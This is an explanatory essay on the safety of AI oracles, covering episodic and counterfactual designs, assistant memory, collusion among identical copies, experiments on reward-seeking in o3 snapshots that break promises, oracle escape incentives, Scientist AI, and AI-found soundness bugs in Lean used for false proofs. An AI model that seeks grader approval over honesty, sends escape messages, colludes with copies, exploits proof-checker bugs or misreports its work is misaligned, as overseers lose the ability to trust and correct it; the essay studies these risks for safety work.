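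A bigger weakness is that the theorem covers only what happens eventually. It gives no number of episodes after which BoMAI is safe, and a single early episode could be disastrous. Cohen and colleagues reply that BoMAI would learn very early that an open door means no more reward, well before it knew enough about the outside to make plans there. This claim is plausible, but they do not prove it, and it is the part of the argument that real operators would depend on most.

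The engineer operating BoMAI also cannot load-test a bridge from inside the locked room, so she can only reward a repair plan for convincing her, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues accept this and regard such deception as a failure that people can fix by trial and error. The setup works better for mathematical proofs, which she can check in the room.

### What assistants remember in 2026

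A bare language model has Ord's reset by default, because each conversation starts from the same weights and an empty context. Companies have since added memory, largely so that customers don't have to repeat themselves.

Since April 2025, ChatGPT has been able to draw on all of a user's past conversations, according to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists other sources it may use, including stored files and connected apps such as Gmail. ChatGPT's factual recall rose from 67.9% in 2025 to 82.8% in 2026, according to OpenAI's own figures, reported in Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*.

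Anthropic's Claude saves memories during a conversation and shares them with Cowork, a product that carries out longer tasks. According to Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory was on by default for individuals but off for employees of business customers until they opted in. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* now lists it as on by default in most organisations created since October 31, 2026.

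Users can still close an episode by using a temporary chat in ChatGPT or an incognito chat in Claude, neither of which adds to memory. But ordinary users may find it hard to tell what has carried over. OpenAI warns that its memory summary leaves things out and that the sources shown under an answer may not include everything that shaped it. With Claude, deleting a conversation does not delete the memories made from it.

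Some agents also write notes for their own later sessions. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, starts each session with a fresh context, but according to Anthropic's documentation it then loads an index that Claude wrote earlier, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes, whichever comes first. Twenty-five kilobytes is about 200,000 bits, or roughly a dozen pages. The 2012 paper raised the concern that one incarnation might smuggle a message to the next. Claude Code passes notes between sessions by design, though they are in plain text, which a person can read and delete.

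Businesses can also let several agents share one memory. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes stores that many agents can use at the same time, with a log of which agent and session wrote each entry. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) adds "dreaming", a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, finds patterns that no single agent could see, and updates the shared memory. Customers can review the changes first or let them go through automatically. One customer, Rakuten, credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors. This figure is a customer's claim in a product announcement, but it suggests why few businesses would want to reset their agents' memory.

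The same product deliberately has a grader judge the agent's work in a separate context, so that the agent's reasoning does not influence the grader. A company can therefore easily provide closed episodes when it wants them.

A model's answers can also influence later models through training, though more slowly. OpenAI may use personal chats, which include the model's replies, and remembered information to improve its models unless the user turns this off. By default, it does not train on business customers' content. Resetting the context does not prevent this influence, because training changes the state that the model is reset to. The experiments on subliminal learning showed that traits can sometimes pass this way through data that looks unrelated to them.

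### Whether text carries behavior from one session to another

None of these documents shows a model using memory to pursue a plan. In the best-known case of behavior spreading between sessions, people copied the text by hand. For *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, Lopez (2025) read hundreds and perhaps thousands of Reddit accounts whose owners believed they had "awakened" a character in a chatbot, most often in ChatGPT's GPT-4o model. Many owners posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar character in someone else's chatbot, or "spores", files that would let a particular character continue elsewhere. Some wrote manifestos they hoped would end up in later models' training data.

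This looks rather like the secret following in the 2012 paper, with people carrying messages between unconnected copies. But the evidence is anecdotal. Lopez looked for such accounts and saw only people who posted in public, so the number of cases doesn't show how common the pattern is. In the only test, which was informal, Lopez tried a few seeds on the newer GPT-5 and found that about half worked. The surge began around the start of April 2025, before the April 10 expansion of ChatGPT's memory that users blamed for it. The pattern doesn't require the model to intend anything, since a prompt that produces an appealing character will spread if people enjoy sharing it. *Persona Parasitology*, a follow-up, notes that talk of parasites has so far been mostly descriptive, and asks what the idea would predict.

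A larger dataset came from Moltbook, a Reddit-like site that opened in late January 2026 and where AI agents write the posts. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month. Threads that began with hostile posts had significantly more conflict in later replies, and agents posted more after other agents upvoted their posts. Their posts also drifted from the personalities described in their profiles.

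*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion, which it calls "interaction without influence". Its agents ignored feedback and did not adapt to those they talked to, and what they wrote over time seemed to depend on the underlying model or its first instructions. The two studies may conflict less than they appear to, though they do seem to disagree about feedback. A model's reply depends on the thread in its context, so a thread can make one reply hostile without changing how the agent writes next week.

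Both studies measure real effects in large samples, but neither is a controlled experiment. Some topics invite quarrels, so a thread that starts with a hostile post might have turned hostile without it. Researchers would have to insert hostile posts at random to find out. Humans may also have written some of the posts, because an exposed database let anyone take control of any agent on the site, according to a press report cited in *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026).

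### Whether identical copies need to communicate

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) warns that many agents can look like a society when each is only reacting to the same popular post. Such shared reactions may be enough to make an oracle unsafe, even if the agents form no society. Copies of one model have the same weights, so the same context gives them the same probabilities for every next token.

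If a model gives a certain answer with probability p, then about pn of n copies will give it, even if the copies never communicate. Suppose three contractors bidding for the Mill Street repair each ask the same assistant what to charge. If it tends to suggest the same high margin, the county gets three similar high bids from firms that never spoke to each other.

Some experimental evidence supports this. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the worst case from the AISI cybersecurity tests with all their edits in place, Mythos 5 attacked in every replay. Each replay started from the same record, so none needed a message from another.

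Many copies also run at the same time. By the rough estimate quoted earlier, OpenAI produces a terabyte of text a day, which would be about 5,800 answers of 500 tokens every second. If each takes ten seconds to write, about 58,000 are in progress at any moment. Such a service cannot meet Armstrong and O'Rourke's condition that the operators check and reward each answer before asking the next question.

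Deliberate collusion is harder than merely acting alike. The two oracles with 5 bits each would have to settle on the same dangerous message, and each send its own half. If each chooses privately, and picks message i with probability pᵢ, the chance that they choose the same one is

Σ pᵢ².

If two copies choose independently among 1,024 equally attractive messages, the chance that they pick the same one is 1 in 1,024. If each copy would pick one particular message 90% of the time, the chance is at least 81%. A reset does not lower this chance, and may raise it by making the copies more alike.

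Operators could make the copies' answers less likely to match by adding randomness or giving each copy different instructions. But they want every copy to give the same correct result for a bridge's load, so they can vary the copies only on questions with several acceptable answers.

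## Whether an oracle wants only what it is rewarded for

The counterfactual and episodic designs both depend on the fifth premise, that the oracle has no motive beyond its reward. Because Armstrong and O'Rourke define the reward themselves, they can prove that the answer with the highest expected reward is harmless. The argument also requires the oracle to actually choose its answers to get that reward, which no formula for the reward can establish. For a system made like a present-day language model, whether it does so depends on what training produces.

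### What training selects

Training only makes whatever computation led to high scores more likely; it does not give the oracle a motive directly. If two motives lead to the same answers on every training question, they earn the same scores, so training cannot select between them.

Developers might train an oracle on bridge problems with known solutions. An oracle that cares about the truth gives the right answers, but so does one that cares only about its score, or one that hopes a good record will persuade people to let it out. All three get the same scores, and the difference between them appears only when their motives call for different answers.

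Even simple systems sometimes learn something other than what their training was meant to teach. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead, and a program for detecting pneumonia that learned to recognize which hospital had taken the X-ray.

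Training can be seen as selection among "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a model that influence its actions. *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) argues that this vocabulary may fit training better than the usual vocabulary of goals. However, as *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out, the reward evaluates only the motives that a model happens to try out, so the outcome also depends on the model's habits before training.

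Seeking reward is one pattern that might do well. *Physics of RL*, a forum post, gives a toy model of how it could spread during reinforcement learning. In a given training task, let p be the probability that the model reasons about how its answer will score. Let s₁ be its average reward when it does so and s₀ its average reward when it just does the task. Its expected reward is

p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀.

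In the toy model, training makes the oracle reason about its grader more often as long as doing so raises its score. But training also makes the oracle better at the task, and if it soon scores as well without thinking about the grader, that reasoning stays rare. Varied training favors reasoning about the grader, because it may help in many tasks, while a trick learned for one task may be useless in the next. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more varied the training in the toy model must be before it takes over.

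Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a more general mathematical framework. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. The prediction also covers other widely useful skills, such as arithmetic, but it gives a reason to doubt that a broader range of training questions will by itself produce an honest oracle.

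### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for a way to tell a reward-seeking model from one that does what its developers intend. The two behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers gave models false beliefs about the grader and checked whether their behavior changed to fit those beliefs.

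They had a language model write thousands of documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about an imaginary world. In that world, the automatic grader that scores OpenAI's models prefers one style of Python code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how an AI behaved, so that the model could not simply copy an example. If R is the share of programs written in style f, the measure is

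R(grader prefers f, leadership opposes it) − R(grader opposes f, leadership prefers it).

A positive result means the model sides with the grader. In other versions, the grader conflicted with the community of users or with an invented European law.

The researchers found that they had to set two parties' preferences against each other. In early trials that gave only one party's preference, models assumed that everybody else shared it. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. When the preferences conflicted, the researchers correctly identified whom each of three specially trained models was trying to please, at least on short Python tasks.

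They then applied the method to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single reinforcement learning run. The run trained for capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided more with the grader. When the grader was not one of the two parties, the results changed comparatively little.

In the most striking test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, and it could complete its task only by breaking that promise. In each condition, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite of what the grader preferred.

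| Snapshot of o3 | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before it read any of the documents, the late snapshot broke its promise at close to the 87% rate. It became mostly honest once it believed that honesty scored well, even though its makers supposedly wanted the task finished. The gaps between rates are more informative than the rates, because both versions of the documents contained so much about honesty that they made the early snapshot break its promise less often.

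Cheating in training made the effect stronger. The average shift towards the grader was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an openly released OpenAI model, and 86 points in versions that other people had trained to cheat on tests.

These results come from unfinished models on a narrow set of tasks, and Højmark and colleagues cannot rule out that some feature of the documents favored one party. In a first attempt at replication, a course project titled *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published snapshots from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. One project on one model doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always produce a reward-seeker.

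Asking a model about its motives cannot replace such experiments. When Højmark and colleagues openly presented the conflict to GPT-5.5, the model treated it as a test and wrote the code that users preferred. Models can also think about graders without saying so. In training episodes whose prompts did not mention grading, Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of unstated grader awareness about 5% of the time.

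### Whether a reward-seeking oracle would be safe

The counterfactual oracle, which earns no reward for an answer that people read, is safe only if it seeks reward and nothing else. AI safety researchers usually treat reward-seeking as a failure, but on this view the late o3 snapshot is closer to what the design requires than the early one.

However, the design leaves very little room for any other motive. Let ε be the probability that the system erases an answer, and suppose an accurate answer then earns a reward of 1. An honest oracle expects to earn ε. If the oracle also attaches some value v to being free, an escape message is worth (1 − ε) × v to it, because the message works whenever somebody reads it. Escape is the better choice when

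v > ε / (1 − ε).

If the system erases one answer in a hundred, the oracle needs to value freedom only about a hundredth as much as a full reward to prefer pursuing freedom. If the system erased half the answers, the oracle would have to value freedom about as much as a full reward, but the operators would lose half the answers they asked for. The late o3 snapshot still broke 9% of its promises when it believed the grader wanted honesty. Those cases may have been mistakes rather than signs of another motive, but the safety guarantee is so fragile that someone would need to find out which they were before relying on it.

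An oracle could also seek a grader's approval only to protect some other aim, for instance by avoiding retraining. It would then have no reason to keep pleasing graders once they could no longer affect it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish this kind of model from one that values approval for its own sake, but their experiment counts both as reward-seekers. It also doesn't show whether a model is episodic, caring only about the reward for its present answer, or cares about all its future rewards and would accept less now as part of a long plan.

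Even if an oracle seeks only reward, the quality of its answers depends on the grader. If the grader is flawed, the oracle pursues what looks correct, and if there is no grader, nothing ties its behavior to what the developers wanted. The score for a share price forecast is hard to manipulate when an automatic scorer looks up the actual price a week later. A bridge repair plan would more likely be scored by a person, who could be misled by a plan that only looks sound.

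Developers may also find reward-seeking hard to remove. When they penalize a bad answer, a reward-seeking oracle may learn only that graders penalize such answers in that setting. It may then do well on safety tests the same way it did well in training, by giving the answers that graders reward.

### When answers change the training data

A predictor can start to shape events even if it has no motive. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, a company that would have made a profit of 6 makes 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. If developers retrain the oracle every year on the published results, it learns to predict 7.8. The next profit is then 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 7.8 = 8.88, so it learns to predict 8.88. Over the years the forecast and the profit both approach 10.5, even though each version of the oracle has only learned what happened the year before.

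Developers create an incentive to steer events when they choose among versions of an oracle by how accurate they are in use. Suppose a newspaper has two programs that forecast book sales. One estimates sales from reviews and is typically off by 20%. The other confidently names a few titles and is off by only 5%, because readers buy the books it names. If the newspaper keeps the second program for its accuracy, it rewards the program for selling books, even though nobody told it to do so.

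Ordinary training on old records gives a model no credit for changing outcomes, because the recorded outcomes are fixed. If developers instead pick the version with the lowest error after release, they give credit both for forecasting accurately and for changing outcomes in ways that reduce the error. In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues named this kind of change *auto-induced distributional shift*, meaning a change in a learning system's data that the system itself causes.

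Everitt and colleagues look for such incentives using a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. A system can have an incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from it to the system's reward. For a forecaster scored while in use, one arrow runs from its answer to the world and a second from the world to its score. This path shows only that an incentive is possible, but breaking it removes the incentive. Erasing answers removes the first arrow. The alternative is to remove the second, so that what happens after an answer never affects the training of the system that gave it.

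### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues propose a design called Scientist AI, which they want to train so that it is very unlikely to develop preferences in the first place. They write that earlier work on oracles instead tried to contain a fully formed superintelligence. They blame unwanted goals on the current practices of training on human text, which may teach a model to imitate human drives, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers for their effect on whoever evaluates them.

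Their first measure is to separate claims from facts in the training data. If a brochure promises that a sealant lasts 20 years, the data record only that the manufacturer wrote this, with the source and the date. Whether the sealant does last 20 years is a separate statement, which the predictor has to assign a probability. Suppose it starts at 50%, and the manufacturer would make the promise 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The probability after reading the brochure is then

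(0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5) = 0.6.

The predictor has to explain why somebody wrote a text, whether that text is a promise in a brochure or a wish for power or survival. A model trained to imitate brochures would repeat the promise. The predictor gets no reward for expressing a wish for power or survival itself.

Their second measure is *consequence-invariant* training, in which every adjustment to the predictor depends only on a fixed set of data and the predictor's initial probabilities. This rules out reinforcement learning aimed at future events and the newspaper's method of keeping whichever version did best after release. Developers may still train a new predictor on a record of later events, but the record would include that a forecast was published, so the new predictor could learn how publication affects events instead of drifting towards 10.5.

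The third measure is a guardrail. Before the system releases an answer, the predictor estimates the probability p₁ of a specified harm if the answer goes out and the probability p₀ if it doesn't. The system withholds the answer if

log(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − log(p₀ / (1 − p₀)) > α,

where α is a limit that people set. Raising the risk of a disaster from 1% to 2% gives about 0.7, the same as raising it from 0.01% to 0.02%, so the test responds to how much an answer multiplies a risk, even a small one.

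### What the theorem assumes

The predictor judges the danger of its own answers, so a bad predictor could wave its own plans through. The main theorem concerns the chance that training produces such a predictor. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if, even behind the guardrail, it would raise the odds of a specified harm beyond a set threshold. They group all possible predictors by how well they fit the training objective and prove that

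probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training, when the weights are random. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If one predictor in a trillion is initially dangerous and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common, the probability is at most one in a billion.

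Those numbers are invented, and the paper gives no measured ones. The inequality is simple, and nearly all the difficulty is in showing that C and R are small. The argument for a small R is that a complicated harm requires the predictor to underestimate danger on many questions in a coordinated way, which random errors would almost never do. The argument for a small C is that consequence-invariant training has no signal that favors dangerous predictors, so it could make them more common only by accident.

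The argument for R is easier to doubt, because errors in a neural network are rarely independent. If they were, a plan that needs 12 underestimates, each with a one in ten chance, would get all 12 once in a trillion times. But a single learned habit, such as trusting anything that looks like routine maintenance, could produce all 12. Bengio and colleagues reply that even a hidden goal-seeking process would have to sustain an unusual pattern of errors, which would make it rare at any given level of fit. That is plausible, but only experiments on real networks could settle it.

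The safety case also depends on neutral starting probabilities and data that nobody has slanted. It assumes that a perfectly honest predictor would be safe behind the guardrail. That assumption fails if the data contain too little about some danger for anyone to foresee it.

The theorem does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, or people who use a good predictor for harmful ends. It covers only harms that are unlikely to result from one wrong answer, so it excludes a single false "yes" about the school bus on the Mill Street bridge. It also excludes prompt injection, interactions between several predictors, and agents that developers build on top of a predictor.

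Much of the design is still a specification. Bengio and colleagues state what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, but they do not supply a finished method, and applying one to a large part of the web would be a huge task. They also worry that, because most text consists of claims, the predictor may not learn to judge facts outside science and mathematics. They expect it to learn this anyway, because one fact can explain many people's claims, but they accept that this needs testing.

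They also concede that they have not fully solved the problem of *eliciting latent knowledge*, which is how to get a model to report what it actually believes. Their predictor would have to express its reasoning as statements and assign probabilities to them, so a false justification should conflict with its other estimates. This check would not cover beliefs that the predictor cannot put into words.

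Another difficulty is commercial. Developers could follow the rules within each training run but still abandon any predictor whose answers customers disliked, then change the training method for the next one. Over several generations, this would again select predictors by the consequences of their answers, though more slowly.

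## What a formal proof checker guarantees

If no one can establish an oracle's goals, operators need answers that are safe to use whatever those goals are. The sixth premise of the safety argument, a sound checker, is meant to ensure this. Its strongest version comes from mathematics, where people can rely on any answer with a machine-checked proof, no matter who wrote the proof or why. The proof-checking oracles described earlier depend on this.

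A checker is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer. If K(s, t) is the result of checking t as a proof of statement s, soundness means that

K(s, t) = accept only if s follows from the axioms,

where the axioms are the few assumptions that the whole system starts from. A sound checker may still reject correct answers. One that rejected everything would be perfectly sound, though useless.

### How Lean checks a proof

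A *proof assistant* is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, one step at a time. AI companies mostly use Lean. Rocq and Isabelle are older alternatives.

In Lean, a statement is a *type* and a proof is a *term* of that type, much as 7 is a term of the type "whole number". A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. Suppose the county engineer has two terms:

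- `rule` is a proof that every bridge over 60 years old needs an inspection.
- `age` is a proof that the Mill Street bridge is over 60 years old.

In Lean, the expression `rule MillStreet age` applies a general rule about bridges to the Mill Street bridge and a proof about its age. The result is a proof that the bridge needs an inspection. To check it, Lean confirms that Mill Street is a bridge and that `age` proves exactly what `rule` requires. A proof of some other bridge's age would have the wrong type, so the check would fail. A research proof has far more steps, but Lean checks each of them in much the same way.

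In Lean, the *kernel* checks proofs. Everything else, including the libraries, the programs that search for proofs and any AI, only produces terms for the kernel to check. A mistake in those parts can make a proof fail, but it should never make a false theorem pass, and persuasive writing has no effect on the kernel.

A single flaw in the kernel can make it possible to prove any statement, true or false. Lean has a statement called `False`, which has no proof if the system is sound. Every statement follows from `False`, so anyone who proved it could prove every other statement and its negation. People who test proof assistants therefore try to prove `False`.

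### Results that nobody has to take on trust

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP within four hours of each other. Leslie Valiant proposed this conjecture in 1979 as an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. It concerns how many additions and multiplications certain formulas need, including the *permanent* of a matrix, which is the determinant formula with every minus sign changed to a plus. Computers calculate determinants quickly, but the proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut in ordinary arithmetic.

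Anthropic's 70-page paper comes with roughly 73,000 lines of Lean in 324 files, according to Faisal's *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (2026). OpenAI's Lean version has about 440,000 lines and reaches the same conclusion by a different route, according to 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026).

In the same week, an OpenAI model disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, also with a Lean proof. The conjecture was that the number of edges needed to walk from one corner of a many-dimensional solid to another never exceeds some fixed polynomial in the number of faces and dimensions. Huiberts recalls in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that experts had disagreed about whether it was true. Because Lean checked the proof, neither side has to trust OpenAI or its model.

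OpenAI distinguishes between results with and without formal proofs. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of its model's papers as of October 7, quotes the company's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues."

Some answers are easy to check even without a proof assistant. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had worked out the origin of the "seed" numbers used in widely adopted US cryptography standards. Some people had suspected that the National Security Agency chose the seeds to create a backdoor, but they came from an ordinary random number generator started from the clock. Filippo Valsorda, who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, reproduced the result. Anyone could run the generator again and compare the numbers, so accepting the answer didn't require trusting Claude.

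Proofs about software can also hold up under testing. For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026), Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip, a file compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. One of its theorems states that decompressing a compressed file of less than a gigabyte always gives back the original. Gopinathan removed the proofs and had a Claude agent attack the code. In over 105 million automated runs, the agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's Lean code.

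Two bugs turned up outside the proofs. One was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which had no theorems. A 156-byte file with a declared content size of several exabytes could crash it. The other was in the Lean runtime, the code that every Lean program needs to run.

### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise triples it and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every starting number eventually reaches 1.

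On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a disproof he had produced with AI assistance. It had no missing steps, and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did nanoda, a separate kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. But the disproof was invalid because it exploited a bug in each kernel.

Lean's bug involved *inductive types*, which people define by listing the ways to build their members. For example, a family tree could be a name and a list of smaller family trees, so that the type being defined appears inside another type, the list. To check such a definition, the kernel replaces the inner part with a temporary type. If the surrounding type had a parameter that its members never used, the temporary type omitted that parameter, and the kernel never fully checked it. A nonsensical expression there could go undetected and later help to prove `False`.

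In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian posted long extracts from the developers' account of the bug, which explains how the proof also got past nanoda. Nanoda did check the hidden expression, but because of an unrelated bug it didn't verify the type name in a *projection*, an expression that takes one component out of a larger object. Kumar's proof hid a faulty projection in the one place that Lean's kernel didn't inspect, and the version of nanoda then in use accepted it.

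Jeremy Chen had already reported the nanoda bug, and a fix had come out about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but cannot rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, suggested that both bugs surfaced at the same time because models had become strong enough to find them.

On July 28, Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. The Lean team posted a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the notes for the corrected version, credits Kumar with the discovery and urges people who check untrusted proofs to update nanoda as well. A proof that exploited the bug could get past even *comparator*, the tool the Lean team recommends for proofs from people who might cheat. The team promised more testing and more independent kernels.

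Kumar was not trying to fool anyone for long. According to *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, he published the disproof as part of the launch of his company, which uses a competing checker he co-wrote. Anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the trick, but people reviewed it because it claimed to settle a famous problem. The same bug could have proved any statement, and a false proof that a county's load calculator never overstates a bridge's strength would have attracted much less attention.

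### Searching for proofs of False

In March 2026, Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6 to search for soundness bugs. The search produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq and none in Lean's official kernel. That was a good result for Lean, but it showed only that one model had failed to find a bug in the kernel, and by the end of July people working with AI had found two.

Patrick Hulin found the other July bug a few days before Gopinathan's report, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) describes it as less serious. A malicious program could exploit it only by running in the same process as the kernel, where it already had easier ways to cheat. The bug did not affect Comparator.

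The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) reports that OpenAI's internal models then found three more ways to prove `False`. Even a small kernel relies on a good deal of ordinary software, and one of the three exploited a flaw in that software rather than in the logic. Lean counts how many parts of a program are using each object in memory. On a computer with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could push that count past its maximum and corrupt the object.

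Trail of Bits, a security company, found a different kind of fault while testing GPT-5.6 on code review. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* shows Lean's editor displaying its usual marks of approval beside a proof only a few lines long. Lean can evaluate an expression either by its logical definition or by running compiled code, which is faster. For a certain slice of text, one text-handling function gave an empty result by definition, but its compiled code returned the whole text. Combining the two results gave a contradiction, which could be used to "prove" any statement.

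Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, and the list for this proof included an extra one, which showed that the proof relied on compiled code. An operator who read the list would have seen the problem, which was not a kernel bug.

Other proof assistants have had similar failures. In early 2026, Agda's public issue tracker listed 83 reports labeled "false", nine of them still open. Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* that people had found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

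These bugs are no reason to doubt ordinary Lean proofs. The three that OpenAI found all need deliberately constructed input, so a mathematician's honest mistake will not trigger them. But an oracle with motives of its own might construct such input. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* already puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

Training could also teach a model to look for these bugs. When developers reward a model for every proof that Lean accepts, they reward exploits along with valid proofs. Max, a formal-methods specialist who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, thinks this may already have happened, since OpenAI's models may have found some of these bugs without being asked to.

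Max has bet his co-author Thomas $256 that within a year, an AI-generated Lean proof will pass comparator and survive at least 48 hours of expert attention before anyone finds the flaw. Thomas also expects more soundness bugs, but he thinks people will catch the flawed proof sooner. Comparator turns each proof into plain data, which experts can examine without running any of the author's code, and an exploit that passes one test tends to fail others. For example, when someone writes the faulty definition from the Collatz disproof as ordinary Lean code, Lean rejects it before it reaches the kernel. This is a good argument about proofs that experts decide to examine, but it is less reassuring for an oracle that answers hundreds of routine questions.

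### Proving the wrong theorem

Even a perfect kernel confirms only the theorem as written, which may differ from the one its author had in mind. Suppose the engineer wants to prove that no vehicle will exceed a bridge's capacity. She decides that the capacity minus the load must never be negative, and an assistant writes this in Lean:

`theorem safe (capacity load : ℕ) : capacity - load ≥ 0 := Nat.zero_le _`

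The part after `:=` is the proof, and Lean accepts it. But ℕ contains only whole numbers from zero upwards, so Lean defines subtraction on it to stop at zero. If a 40-ton truck drives onto a bridge that can carry 20 tons, Lean calculates 20 − 40 = 0, and the theorem holds because 0 ≥ 0. It holds for every truck and every bridge, so it can't show whether a bridge can safely carry a truck.

She should have asked for a proof of `load ≤ capacity`. No general proof of that exists, because it is false for this truck. To prove it for her own bridge, she would have to add facts about the bridge and the vehicles allowed on it.

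People who write Lean professionally make the same mistake. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five public collections of formal problems, found several where subtraction of this kind had silently changed the meaning. In other cases, the translation left out a necessary condition or included contradictory ones. A theorem with contradictory conditions is true whatever its conclusion, because nothing can satisfy them.

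AI translators can introduce such errors too. *FaithformBench* (2026) gives an example in which a model called Kimina translated an invalid claim about a number x with 3ˣ = 5. In the original claim, x is about 1.46, but Kimina changed x to a whole number. No whole number satisfies the equation, so the translation was true no matter what it claimed about x.

*LeanSide* (2026) reports error rates for a system that translates students' proofs into Lean and checks them. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%), but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In 12 of these 40 cases, a student's small slip stopped the Lean version from compiling, so the system repaired the slip and checked the repaired step, although its instructions told it to preserve the student's meaning. Students' exercises may not be typical of research, but the pattern is worrying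 because a checker is meant to catch incorrect steps.

Better translation methods reduce the problem but have not yet removed it. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares statements by what they imply and what implies them, and uses this comparison to guide the translator. With this guidance, 47% fewer translations drifted from the original meaning, so about half of these errors remained.

The gap between a formal theorem and its ordinary-language version also matters for major results. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long the hardest logic puzzles must take to solve. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), the theorem in OpenAI's Lean proof is weaker than the one OpenAI announced. Anthropic's paper states that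 AI models compared its Lean proof with the printed one. A kernel cannot make that comparison because the printed version is in ordinary language.

### What is left for people to check

Operators can address much of this with an updated version of Comparator. They write the theorem in a trusted file before they see any proof. Comparator builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, exports it as data and runs it through the kernel. It then confirms that the oracle proved the theorem in the file and used only axioms on an approved list. According to Reservoir, Lean's package directory, Comparator can also run nanoda, although the example configuration there leaves it off.

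Using several kernels helps if they have different bugs. Results for four of the bugs in Lean's official kernel show that they often do, but not always.

| Bug in the official kernel | Would nanoda have caught a false proof? |
|---|---|
| Unchecked parameter (the Collatz disproof) | Yes, if up to date |
| Stored comparisons that depended on the order of earlier ones | Yes |
| Faulty test of whether something is a proposition | No, it accepted the same false proof |
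| Overflowing memory count | Yes |

A third checker, lean4lean, is believed to be free of the bug that fooled both of the others, but it had the Collatz bug because its author adapted the affected code from the official kernel. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*, a page on a site that tests Lean checkers against each other, warns that lean4lean is "not really an independent implementation".

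A check in a different proof assistant is more independent still. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample, found with help from Claude Fable, to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. On the same day, others checked it in Lean, while *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) checked it in Isabelle. The counterexample is a single explicit formula, so checking it twice took little work. Translating 440,000 lines of Lean into Isabelle would be a much larger job, though AI could presumably do most of it.

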